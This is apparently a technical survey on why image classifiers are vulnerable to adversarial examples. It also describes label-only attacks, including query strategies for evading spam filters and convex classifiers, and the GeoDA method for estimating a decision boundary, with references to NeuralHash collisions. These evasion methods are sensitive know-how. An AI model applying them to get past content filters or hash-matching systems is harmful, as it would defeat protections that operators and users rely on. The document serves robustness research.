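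This links simpler behaviour along blends with better accuracy on new images, but it doesn't show how close to linear a typical network is. The effective degree depends on how much the output changes as well as on how much it bends. The curve $\alpha^2/2$, which rises only to 0.5, has an effective degree of 0.375 and so counts as simpler than a straight line rising to 1. A normalised version removes this dependence on size, but still doesn't give the largest distance from the straight line between the two ends. The measurement suggested earlier for NeuralHash, which compares the features of each blended image with the same blend of the original images' features, would show directly how close to linear current encoders are.

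An answer to this question would apply only to blends. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares pixel blends with sequences of images in which something actually changes gradually. The features of the blends could follow a substantially different path from those of the real sequences. A network could therefore be almost perfectly linear along the blend between two photographs and still respond quite differently when the scene changes from one to the other.

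## Does near-linearity explain adversarial examples?

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a tiny change to a picture can flip a network's answer because networks are too close to linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, since a sharp bend in the output seemed a natural cause. The 2014 argument starts with a classifier that is exactly linear.

### Many small changes in step

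Suppose a classifier computes a single score, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, from the $n$ values of a picture. A change $\eta$ to the picture moves the score by $w \cdot \eta$, whatever the picture shows. An attacker who can change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ does best to raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. The score then rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

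where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, a single brightness level, the score moves by about $590m$. If the attacker chooses the signs of the changes at random instead, their effects mostly cancel. With all weights of size $m$, the score then typically moves by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about $1.5m$. The first change has 388 times the effect of the second, even though both alter every value by exactly one level and have the same $\ell_2$ length.

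A classifier should ignore pixel differences of less than one level, because an ordinary image file can't record them, but a linear classifier adds up every contribution, however small. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", in which a faint pattern that matches the classifier's weights can outweigh much stronger patterns that don't.

Blending uses neither an aligned nor a random direction. In the toy model of NeuralHash, a blend of about 2% changes the code for half of all pairs. If the two photographs differ by 80 levels (RMS), that blend has an $\ell_2$ length of about 7.8 on NeuralHash's scale from −1 to 1. The gradient attack of Hintersdorf and colleagues needed 0.72 on average, about a tenth as much. A nearly straight curve along a blend is therefore weak evidence of how steep the network is in its worst direction.

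### Attacks that take one step

To apply the argument to a network, Goodfellow and colleagues treated its loss $J$ as if it were linear around the picture. The best change is then

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J),$$

which takes a single gradient computation. They named this the fast gradient sign method. For a linear model with two classes, it gives exactly the most damaging change of its size. For a deep network, it works well only if the gradient at the picture remains a fair guide over the whole step.

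| Model | Pictures | ε | Error | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (one linear layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. Random guessing among ten digits would be wrong 90% of the time, so the attack made the linear model do worse than guessing.

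The units of a radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, respond strongly only to pictures close to a stored template, so the network's confidence fades as a picture moves away. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but its confidence in those mistakes was almost zero, compared with 60.6% confidence on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as evidence that nonlinear models resist the attack. However, the RBF network's output is also nearly flat across most of the input space, so the comparison doesn't show whether the resistance came from its nonlinearity or its small slopes. RBF networks also generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained deeper versions, those nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high error even on their training data.

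Goodfellow and colleagues gave two further arguments. First, if adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should remove most of them, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still got 91.1% of the altered digits wrong. Second, an example made for one network often fools another, which is hard to explain if each network is nonlinear in its own way. They suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. On digits that both models got wrong, softmax regression gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network on 54.3% of their shared mistakes, far above the 11% expected if the nine wrong digits were equally likely. They attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network, but it could also mean that all three models rely on the same patterns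 in the data.

### Linear classifiers that resist

The product $\varepsilon m n$ is large only in comparison with something else. What the attacker has to overcome is the margin, so the attack succeeds when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\text{margin}}{mn}.$$

If the margin grows in proportion to $n$, extra dimensions don't help the attacker. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this their first objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They trained two linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, one on the usual 28 by 28 pixel images and one on copies enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a change of $\ell_2$ length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The RMS change per pixel was nearly the same, 0.164 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, even though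 the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

Enlarging a digit favours this objection, because each new pixel nearly repeats its neighbours and adds to the margin in the same way. If the weights were unrelated to the picture, the score would grow only with $\sqrt{n}$, while the attacker's effect would still grow with $n$. Dimension therefore matters when the weights align poorly with what the pictures visibly show.

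Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. If each of the 5,000 weights on the right is 1, a black half scores 0, a white half scores 5,000, and the boundary is at 2,500. An aligned change of one brightness level moves the score by only 20. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and then a person couldn't tell the class either.

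Their third objection is that the change that fools a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s is plainly visible and looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the changes that fool deep networks on photographs are invisible and look like noise. So even if linear classifiers have a weakness, it may not be the same one that deep networks have.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation is that real pictures occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pictures, and that a boundary can separate two classes well while running very close to both. The two-pixel camera shows how. Suppose the first pixel is 0.2 in every night picture and 0.8 in every day picture, while the second is always within 0.01 of 0.5. Two linear classifiers both get every picture right:

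- The first answers "day" when $x_1 > 0.5$. From the night picture (0.2, 0.5), its boundary is 0.3 away.
- The second answers "day" when $x_1 + 10(x_2 - 0.5) > 0.5$. Its boundary is only 0.03 away, because brightening the second pixel slightly has ten times the effect of brightening the first.

No test on real pictures would reveal the difference, because the second pixel hardly varies in them. An attacker can vary it freely.

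To measure the tilt, Tanay and Griffin compare a classifier with one that assigns each picture to the class whose average picture is nearer. The deviation angle is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. It is 0° for the first camera classifier and 84° for the second. If the boundary passes midway between the two class averages, its distance from them is proportional to the cosine of this angle. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting a boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of pictures. If that direction is perpendicular to the line between the class averages, the tilt also reduces the boundary's distance from them to less than a sixth of what it was.

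Some tilt in the boundary improves accuracy, because directions of low variance can carry information about the class. The rest is overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin reduced in their linear classifiers by penalising large weights during training. Their analysis covers only flat boundaries, so it applies to deep networks only by analogy. But it shows that two classifiers can be equally linear and accurate while one is far easier to fool.

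### Do attacks follow straight stretches?

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation on networks with ExactLine, their method of finding every bend along a line. They drew a line from each test picture to the version produced by the fast gradient sign method, and counted how many linear regions it crossed per unit of distance. If a picture and its attacked version shared a region, the count would show no crossings. In fact the lines crossed many regions, and more than lines of the same length in random directions. The table gives the number for the attack direction divided by the number for a random one:

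| Training | MNIST, median ratio | CIFAR-10, median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 1.84 |

DiffAI trains a network using provable limits on how much its output can change. The networks in the last row were trained on examples produced by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps.

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation. Their count of linear regions refutes only a strict version of that assumption, in which the network is exactly linear between the picture and its attacked version. Goodfellow and colleagues had described their own network's scores as piecewise linear, and a function with many slight bends can still be nearly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and also measured the gradient in each region between the two pictures.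 On average, it differed from the gradient at the starting picture by more than 250%.

This is more damaging, but it still doesn't show whether the attack's effect is linear, because much of the difference may lie in directions the attack doesn't use. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at the start and (1, 2.5) everywhere else. The difference is 250% of the starting gradient's length, but a step along the first axis raises the output by exactly the amount predicted from the starting gradient.

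Comparing attacks of different lengths gives more direct evidence. If the loss were linear around a picture, one step would already be the best possible attack, and further steps would gain nothing. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to four brightness levels, before and after a short extra period of training on adversarial examples. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

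| Network | One step | 7 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After extra adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Normally trained ResNet-18s in the same paper get about 95% of unaltered pictures right. A single step therefore removed about 57 points of accuracy, and taking more steps to follow the curve of the loss removed nearly all of the remaining 38. A linear approximation explains much but not all of the original network's weakness. Extra steps hardly helped the attacker against the network in the second row, so its loss was more nearly linear, and it was also harder to fool.

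### Slope and curvature

Linearity seemed to be the cause of the weakness in 2014 but the cure in 2018. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explicitly say that linearity of the loss is beneficial, contrary to the earlier hypothesis. Part of the explanation for this apparent contradiction is that "linear" describes how little a function bends, not how steeply it rises.

They worked out how the two combine. Let $c$ be how far the loss can rise before the label changes, $\|g\|$ the length of the loss's gradient, and $\nu$ its greatest upward curvature, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope increases in any direction. After a step of length $r$, the loss has risen by at most $\|g\|r + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving gives a lower limit on the smallest change that can fool the network:

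$$\|r^*\| \geq \frac{2c}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + 2\nu c}}.$$

As the curvature goes to zero, the limit becomes $c/\|g\|$, the margin divided by the slope, which is the distance to a flat boundary. Some values for $c = 1$ show how much each quantity matters:

| Slope | Curvature | Smallest change that could fool the network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
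| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.59 |

The functions in the first and fifth rows are both perfectly linear, yet one is twenty times easier to fool than the other. Removing the curvature from a gentle function more than triples the distance needed to fool it, but it doesn't help when the function is steep.

The limit is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In the networks Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured, the cosine of the angle between these directions averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The formula treats the loss as a parabola, so it describes a real network only approximately. It also can't use the exact curvature of a ReLU network's scores, which is zero inside every linear region. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measured how much the gradient changed over a short,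 finite step.

To find out whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, researchers trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to eight levels, a normally trained ResNet-18 classified 0% of images correctly, the network with the penalty 36.3%, and an adversarially trained one 43.7%. Lower curvature therefore seems to account for much of the benefit of adversarial training, although the penalty may also have changed the slope and the margin, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of curvature. The penalty also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 94.9% to 81.2%.

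Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) also fail to separate slope from curvature in an experiment in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They tried to make MNIST classifiers less linear by penalising large weights, but smaller weights make a function less steep without necessarily making it less linear. The penalty clearly changed how confident the classifiers were on attacked digits, but its effect on accuracy was inconsistent.

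### Straight scores and bent losses

The two sides also measured different functions. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's scores, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied its loss, and one can be linear where the other is curved.

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes scores the correct class 3 points above the other. The probability of the correct class is then 95%, and the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.05. An attack that puts the correct class 3 points behind lowers the probability to 5% and raises the loss to 3.05. The score changes in exact proportion to the attack, but the gradient of the loss at the start predicts a final loss of only 0.33. The prediction is too low because the loss rises slowly while the correct class is well ahead and faster as its lead shrinks.

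Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used the size of this kind of error as a measure of linearity. For a picture $x$ with loss $\ell(x)$, they take the worst error of the gradient's prediction over all allowed changes $\delta$:

$$\gamma = \max_{\delta}\left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)\right|.$$

For the linear classifier in the example, $\gamma$ is at least 2.7. An attack can't change the loss by more than the change the gradient predicts plus $\gamma$. The predicted change can be as large as $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is now the average size of the gradient's components, so the 2014 argument describes this part of the bound. The other part, $\gamma$, is the damage due to curvature.

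Making $\gamma$ small also limits the slope, because this loss can't fall below zero. Let $s$ be the largest rise that the gradient predicts for an allowed change. For the opposite change it predicts a fall of $s$. The true loss there is at least zero and within $\gamma$ of the prediction, so $s$ can be no more than $\ell(x) + \gamma$. It follows that, for every allowed change,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \leq 2\ell(x) + 2\gamma.$$

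If a network gives the correct class a probability of 95% and $\gamma$ is 0.1, no allowed change can push that probability below 74%, so with two classes the label can't change. A nearly linear loss around a confidently and correctly classified picture therefore rules out a successful attack. Linear scores don't rule one out, because a score can fall as far in one direction as it rises in the other.

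Qin and colleagues found that $\gamma$ depends on the strength of the attacks used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight levels, it was around 10 when they trained against attacks of one or two steps and around 0.1 with four steps or more. Training against the weaker attacks made the loss so nonlinear that its gradient was a poor guide for the attacker, but adversarial examples still existed and stronger attacks found them. Nonlinearity alone can therefore make a network look safe when it is still vulnerable.

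Penalising $\gamma$ directly made networks more robust, and adding a penalty on the slope helped further on ImageNet. The resulting network classified 47% of ImageNet pictures correctly under a strong attack of up to four levels, a record in 2019. Training was five times faster than ordinary adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the same measure to stop networks from suddenly losing their robustness when they train against attacks that take little compute.

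The formula in the previous subsection gives a certified radius if the curvature has a proven upper limit everywhere, rather than an estimate near one picture. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such limits layer by layer. When no layer can lengthen a change that passes through it, the limit for the whole network is the sum of its layers' limits.

### Networks with random weights

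For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved a version of the linear explanation. These networks have a single output $f(x)$, whose sign gives one of two answers. If a ReLU network adds no constants, doubling the input doubles the output, and $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. If such a network is nearly linear around $x$, the distance to its boundary, as a share of the picture's own length, is

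$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|x\|},$$

which is the size of the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the picture. When the weights are random, the gradient has nothing to do with the picture, so in $d$ dimensions this cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 150,528 dimensions that is 0.26%. If the values in the picture have an RMS size of 0.5, the change is equivalent to about a third of a brightness level.

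The harder part is proving that the gradient stays useful over that distance. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that it stays useful for long enough that an attacker can flip the sign by following it in small steps. Their proof doesn't need the gradient's direction to stay the same, so it doesn't establish near-linearity. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) did establish near-linearity, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. With a smooth activation function and a picture of length $\sqrt{d}$, the output and the gradient are both about 1 in size, while the curvature is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A step of length about 1 can therefore flip the sign while changing the gradient by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bubeck and colleagues describe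 their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with more layers.

| Theorem | Networks it covers | Attack that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed number of ReLU layers, each far narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
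| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers; with ReLU, a hidden layer wider than the input but not exponentially wide | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number of ReLU layers, with no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | One gradient step |

All three assume independent, normally distributed weights and an input chosen without regard to the weights. The attacks succeed with high probability but aren't guaranteed to work on every network. For two-layer ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues also found that a single direction works for nearly any input, which resembles the "universal" alterations researchers have found for trained networks.

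The theorem for deeper networks describes a limit and gives no usable figures for real networks. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer, an input of 150,528 values and the proof's unknown constant set to 1, the required width would be about $10^{258}$. They also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the size of the input, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so an attacker cannot change the output much. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers random versions of the convolutional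 networks used for images.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. Szymkowiak and colleagues' measurements suggest that modern image encoders don't, since a vision transformer's gradient was reliable over a much shorter distance after training than before. Daniely and Schacham also attacked small networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. For most digits, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original, compared with a picture length of 28. So trained networks are vulnerable too, but the theorems don't establish that they are vulnerable for the same reason as untrained ones.

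### Useful but fragile features

Training helps explain why the weights point where they do. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over fragile ones.

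"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each training picture was altered slightly, so that a normally trained network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled with that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered so that the network classified it as a cat, and then labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures performed well on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels. It could have learned to recognise real cats only if the faint alterations contained something that real pictures of cats also contain.

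In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. They used an adversarially trained network to make new training pictures that kept only the features it used. They started each new picture from an unrelated one and adjusted it until the network's features for it matched those for the original. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used a normally trained network's features instead, the resulting network still had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the network and the training method. This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data find the same fragile features, whether or not they resemble a linear classifier.

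Fragile features can fit the linear explanation. Suppose the pictures in two classes differ, on average, by one brightness level in each of the 150,528 values, up in some and down in others. Each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 51 levels, so nobody could see the difference. A linear classifier can add up all the values using weights of size 1 with the right signs. Its average score is then 295 for one class and −295 for the other, with a standard deviation of 78, and it is wrong about once in 14,000 pictures. Changing every value by one level in the direction that favors the other class moves the score by 590, the distance between the two averages, so the classifier is then right only about once in 14,000 pictures.

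This classifier is both accurate and fragile because it adds up a great many tiny clues. Making it robust would mean making it ignore a real pattern, which would make it less accurate. The classifier also illustrates a disagreement about what counts as an adversarial example. Its weights point from one class average to the other, so Tanay and Griffin's deviation angle is zero. By their account the altered pictures are ordinary members of the other class, but a person would say the pictures hadn't changed. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon.

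Real pixels don't vary independently, so the example shows only that such features are possible. The relabelling experiment is evidence that these features exist in real pictures, but not that they explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes and cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed without using fragile features.

### Theories from 2025 and 2026

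Researchers still commonly cite the linear explanation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cites it when describing adversarial examples as a result of network geometry, not just overfitting. In newer theories, the cause is how networks represent what they have learned.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, a concept from research on the inner workings of networks. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart, but raising one by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. With thousands of overlapping features, an attacker could combine many small side effects into a large one. This resembles the 2014 argument, except that the small effects come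 from overlapping features instead of pixels.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of "machine perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of inputs that a network treats as examples of a concept. If a network's set for "cat" extends in far more directions than a person's, it includes a vast number of pictures in which nobody would see a cat, and some of them will lie close to any given photograph. On this view, removing adversarial examples might require reducing the dimension of these sets. The paper also notes that other researchers have found adversarial examples inside the region of realistic pictures, which is a problem for explanations, such as boundary tilting, that place them outside it.

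## How can an attacker who sees only labels find a small change?

An attacker who sees only labels has to find the boundary between labels by trial and error, most simply by blending the original picture with one that has a different label. A blend that changes a classifier's label is usually easy to see, unlike the faint blends that change a NeuralHash code.

### Blending on a classifier

Suppose a classifier scores "church" 6 points above "French horn" on a photograph of a church and 4 points below it on a photograph of a horn, with no other label close. If the difference changes linearly as the two photographs are blended, it equals $10\alpha - 4$, where $\alpha$ is the church photograph's share of the blend. The label switches at $\alpha = 0.4$, where the blend is 60% horn.

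An attacker who sees only labels can use bisection to find where the label switches along the line between two images. The attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate the switch to within 1/1,024 of the line's length. An attacker who could see the scores, and knew that they changed linearly, could predict the switch from the two ends alone. Bisection works just as well when the scores don't change linearly, but it finds only one switch. If the label changes several times along the line, another switch may be closer to the original.

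Hiding the scores therefore adds only about ten queries to the attacker's search along any one line. Choosing the line is harder. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far pictures lie from ResNet-50's boundary in several directions. The mean $\ell_2$ distance towards a random photograph from another class was 55.2, which is an RMS change of about 36 brightness levels for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The largest change in any single value averaged 36% of the full range. Blending can't change a value by a larger fraction of the range than the second picture's share of the blend, so that share must have averaged at least 36%.

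By comparison, about 2% was typically enough in the toy model of NeuralHash, where the attacker could cross any of 96 randomly placed boundaries. Training pushes a classifier's boundaries away from typical photographs. Moving toward the second photograph wasn't a good way to reach the boundary in Liu and colleagues' test, since random noise reached it at a mean distance of 49.4. Blending is more useful when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "French horn", because noise is unlikely to produce it.

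### Measuring a flat boundary

Most label-only attacks start from a blend or from noise and then look for a better direction. The theory of this search began with spam filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and who can test any other message. The spammer wants the cheapest change to an ideal message $x^a$ that gets it past the filter. The cost is

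$$\sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit.

If a filter compares a single weighted sum with a threshold, a spammer can provably find every weight to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. The spammer can then find a message that passes the filter and differs from the intended one by at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum.

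The two-pixel camera from earlier illustrates the proof. Its boundary is $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$, which the attacker doesn't know:

1. Turn a "night" picture into a "day" picture one pixel at a time. The pixel that flips the label must have a weight other than zero.
2. Bisect on that pixel to reach the boundary, for example at (0.6, 0.8).
3. Darken the first pixel by 0.2, which makes the label "night". Then brighten the second pixel until the label returns to "day", which takes 0.15.

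These two changes cancel, so the weights are in the ratio 0.15 to 0.2, or 3 to 4. This ratio gives the direction of the normal vector. With more features, the attacker repeats the last step for each one.

Under Lowd and Meek's cost function, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. In an image, this could push one pixel value outside its possible range, so attackers on image classifiers usually look for the vector normal to the decision boundary instead. Even if the classifier were linear, measuring 150,528 weights with ten queries each would take 1.5 million queries. The problem is harder when features can only be on or off, because even deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. If every change has the same cost, though, an attacker can still find an attack with at most twice the minimum cost.

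### When one side is convex

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to curved boundaries with a convex region on one side. A region is convex if every blend of two of its points also lies in it. Both sides of a flat boundary are convex. In an image classifier with linear scores, each class's region is also convex, because a label with the highest score for two pictures also has the highest score for every blend of them.

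Their attacker can find a small change without reconstructing the boundary. Suppose the region that the filter blocks is convex and the size of a change is the same weighted sum over features. The attacker picks a size $C$ and tests every change of that size that alters only one feature, up or down. With $D$ features, there are $2D$ of these changes, and they are the corners of a diamond-shaped region containing every change of size $C$ or less. If the filter blocks all the corners, convexity guarantees that it blocks the whole diamond, so the attacker needs a larger change. If a corner gets through, the attacker has a solution of size $C$ and can try a smaller size.

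Ten rounds of bisection on a logarithmic scale narrow a range of costs that spans a factor of 1,024 to within 1%. The query counts for $L$ rounds are as follows. The figures for an image classifier use $L = 10$, and those in the second and fourth rows ignore constants and logarithms.

| Case | Queries | With 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked side convex, all corners each round | up to $2DL$ | 3 million |
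| Blocked side convex, improved search | order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ | 480,000 |
| Blocked side convex, minimum for any method in the worst case | the larger of $D$ and $L$ | 150,528 |
| Other side convex, randomised search | order of $D^5$ | 8 × 10²⁵ |

Finding a nearly minimal change is harder under the $\ell_2$ distance. When the blocked side is convex, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with $D$. Testing the corners rules out far less here, because the largest ball inside the diamond has a radius of only $C/\sqrt{D}$ when all features are weighted equally, or $C/388$ for an image. Covering the rest of a ball takes exponentially many directions.

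Practical attacks on image classifiers use thousands of queries, far fewer than even the minimum in the table, because they stop at a change that may be several times the size of the smallest one. The bounds are also for the worst convex region, and a real network's regions may be easier to escape, though they aren't guaranteed to be convex.

### Estimating the normal vector from labels

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, estimate the whole normal vector at once instead of measuring one weight at a time. They first find a boundary point $x_B$ by bisection. From there they take $N$ random steps $\eta_i$, whose coordinates come from a normal distribution with mean 0, and submit each resulting picture. Let $\rho_i$ be 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is still the original one. The estimate is the direction of

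$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i\,\eta_i.$$

Multiplying by $\rho_i$ reverses every step that did not cross the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the resulting steps all point towards the far side, and their average points roughly along the normal vector.

A short calculation shows how accurate the estimate is. Let the boundary be flat with a normal vector $w$ of length 1, and measure the steps in units that give each coordinate a variance of 1. Each term's component along $w$ is $|w\cdot\eta_i|$, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. In every other direction the average is zero, but random errors remain. After $N$ steps these have a variance of $1/N$ in each direction, so in $d$ dimensions their total squared length is about $d/N$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

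$$\frac{0.80}{\sqrt{0.64 + d/N}}.$$

The distance to a flat boundary is inversely proportional to this cosine. For a picture with 150,528 values:

| Direction | Cosine with the normal | Distance, as a multiple of the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random direction | 0.003 | 388 |
| Estimate from 1,000 labels | 0.065 | 15 |
| Estimate from 10,000 labels | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Estimate from 100,000 labels | 0.55 | 1.8 |
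| Estimate from 1,000 labels, normal in a known 5,000-dimensional subspace | 0.34 | 3.0 |

An estimate with a cosine of 0.065 is almost perpendicular to the true normal, yet it makes the change 25 times shorter than a random direction would. A thousand labels contain at most a thousand bits, which is far too few to describe 150,528 weights but enough to tilt the direction slightly toward the true normal. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the mean squared cosine when the random steps are at right angles to one another. For 1,000 steps, the result also corresponds to a cosine of 0.065.

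Averaging is much more efficient than guessing whole directions and keeping the best. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, averaging reaches an expected cosine of 0.1 with 49 labels. An attacker who guessed directions at random would need about 47 million guesses for an even chance of finding one that good.

Many attacks search only a limited set of directions, because fewer random errors accumulate if that smaller set contains the normal vector (last row of the table). Rahmati and colleagues used the broad wave patterns of the DCT, which also underlies pHash, and reduced the $\ell_2$ size of the change by about 27%. The restriction helps less when part of the normal vector lies outside the chosen directions. If they contain only half of its squared length, the cosine falls from 0.34 to 0.24.

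An attacker can also get directions from a surrogate, a different network that they can examine in full. Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, the surrogate's normal vector is a useful first guess. Rahmati and colleagues used ResNet-34 to guide an attack on ResNet-50, which significantly improved the estimates.

### Why one estimate isn't enough

If the boundary were exactly flat, the attacker should use all the queries at one point, and 20,000 queries would give a cosine of 0.28. Rahmati and colleagues instead work in rounds. After each estimate, they go back to the original picture and move in the estimated direction until the label changes, which gives a new boundary point where they make the next estimate. Of the query schedules they compared, a single round gave the worst results, so the boundary must bend considerably between the starting point and the point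 closest to the original.

Their convergence proof treats the boundary as part of a sphere of radius $R$. Suppose the attacker's direction is off by an angle $\theta_t$ and meets the boundary at distance $r_t$. A perfect estimate of the normal vector there gives a new direction whose error satisfies

$$\sin\theta_{t+1} = \frac{r_t}{R}\sin\theta_t.$$

If $R$ is twice $r_t$, a round roughly halves a small error. On a flat boundary $R$ is infinite, so one perfect estimate would be enough. Rahmati and colleagues prove that the change converges to the smallest possible $\ell_2$ change if the curvature is bounded and $R$ is larger than the shortest distance. The theorem assumes unlimited queries, so it doesn't guarantee a particular result for a real attack.

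When queries are limited, an attacker can use fewer in early rounds, because later rounds shrink the errors made there. Rahmati and colleagues calculate that each round should get $\lambda^{-2/3}$ times as many queries as the one before, where $\lambda$ is the factor by which a round reduces the excess distance. They chose λ = 0.6, so each round gets 41% more queries than the last. If the first round gets 70 queries, fourteen rounds use about 20,000, including about 5,900 in the final round. On a flat boundary, the final estimate would have a cosine of 0.16 and the change would be about six times the smallest possible.

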